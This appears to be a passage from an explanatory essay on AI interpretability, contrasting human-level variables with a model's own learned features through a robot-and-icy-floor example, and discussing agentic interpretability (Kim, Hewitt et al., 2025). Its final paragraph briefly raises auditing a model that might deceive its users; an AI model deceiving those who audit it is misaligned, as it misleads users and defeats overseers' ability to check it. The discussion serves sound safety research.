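An explanation should use human variables when it has to guide a decision about the world, such as whether to salt a floor or allow robots in a hospital. It then needs evidence from the place the decision affects, because the link between ice and shine may differ there. For assigning blame or writing a safety rule, the relevant variable is usually the hazard itself, even if the robot cannot perceive it.

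An explanation should name the model's own variables when it will be used to predict behaviour in new conditions, find the cause of a failure or design a repair. An engineer who believes that the robot responds to ice might add more icy floors to its training. If she knew that it responds to shine, she would add polished dry floors to the training instead, or give the robot a sensor that can tell them from icy ones.

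One sentence can often serve both a manager and an engineer: "The robot slows on shiny floors, and nine in ten shiny floors in the training buildings were icy." The manager can see why the robot usually behaves well, and the engineer can see where it won't.

New words are worth the effort when a concept matters repeatedly and no short human phrase predicts the model's behaviour. Chess players studying AlphaZero are a good example because they can test a new idea by playing it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should actively teach people about itself through conversation, adapting to what each person already knows. This method is less suitable for auditing a model that might deceive its users. They accept that it depends on a cooperative model and that inspecting the network directly may be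 better for high-stakes safety work.
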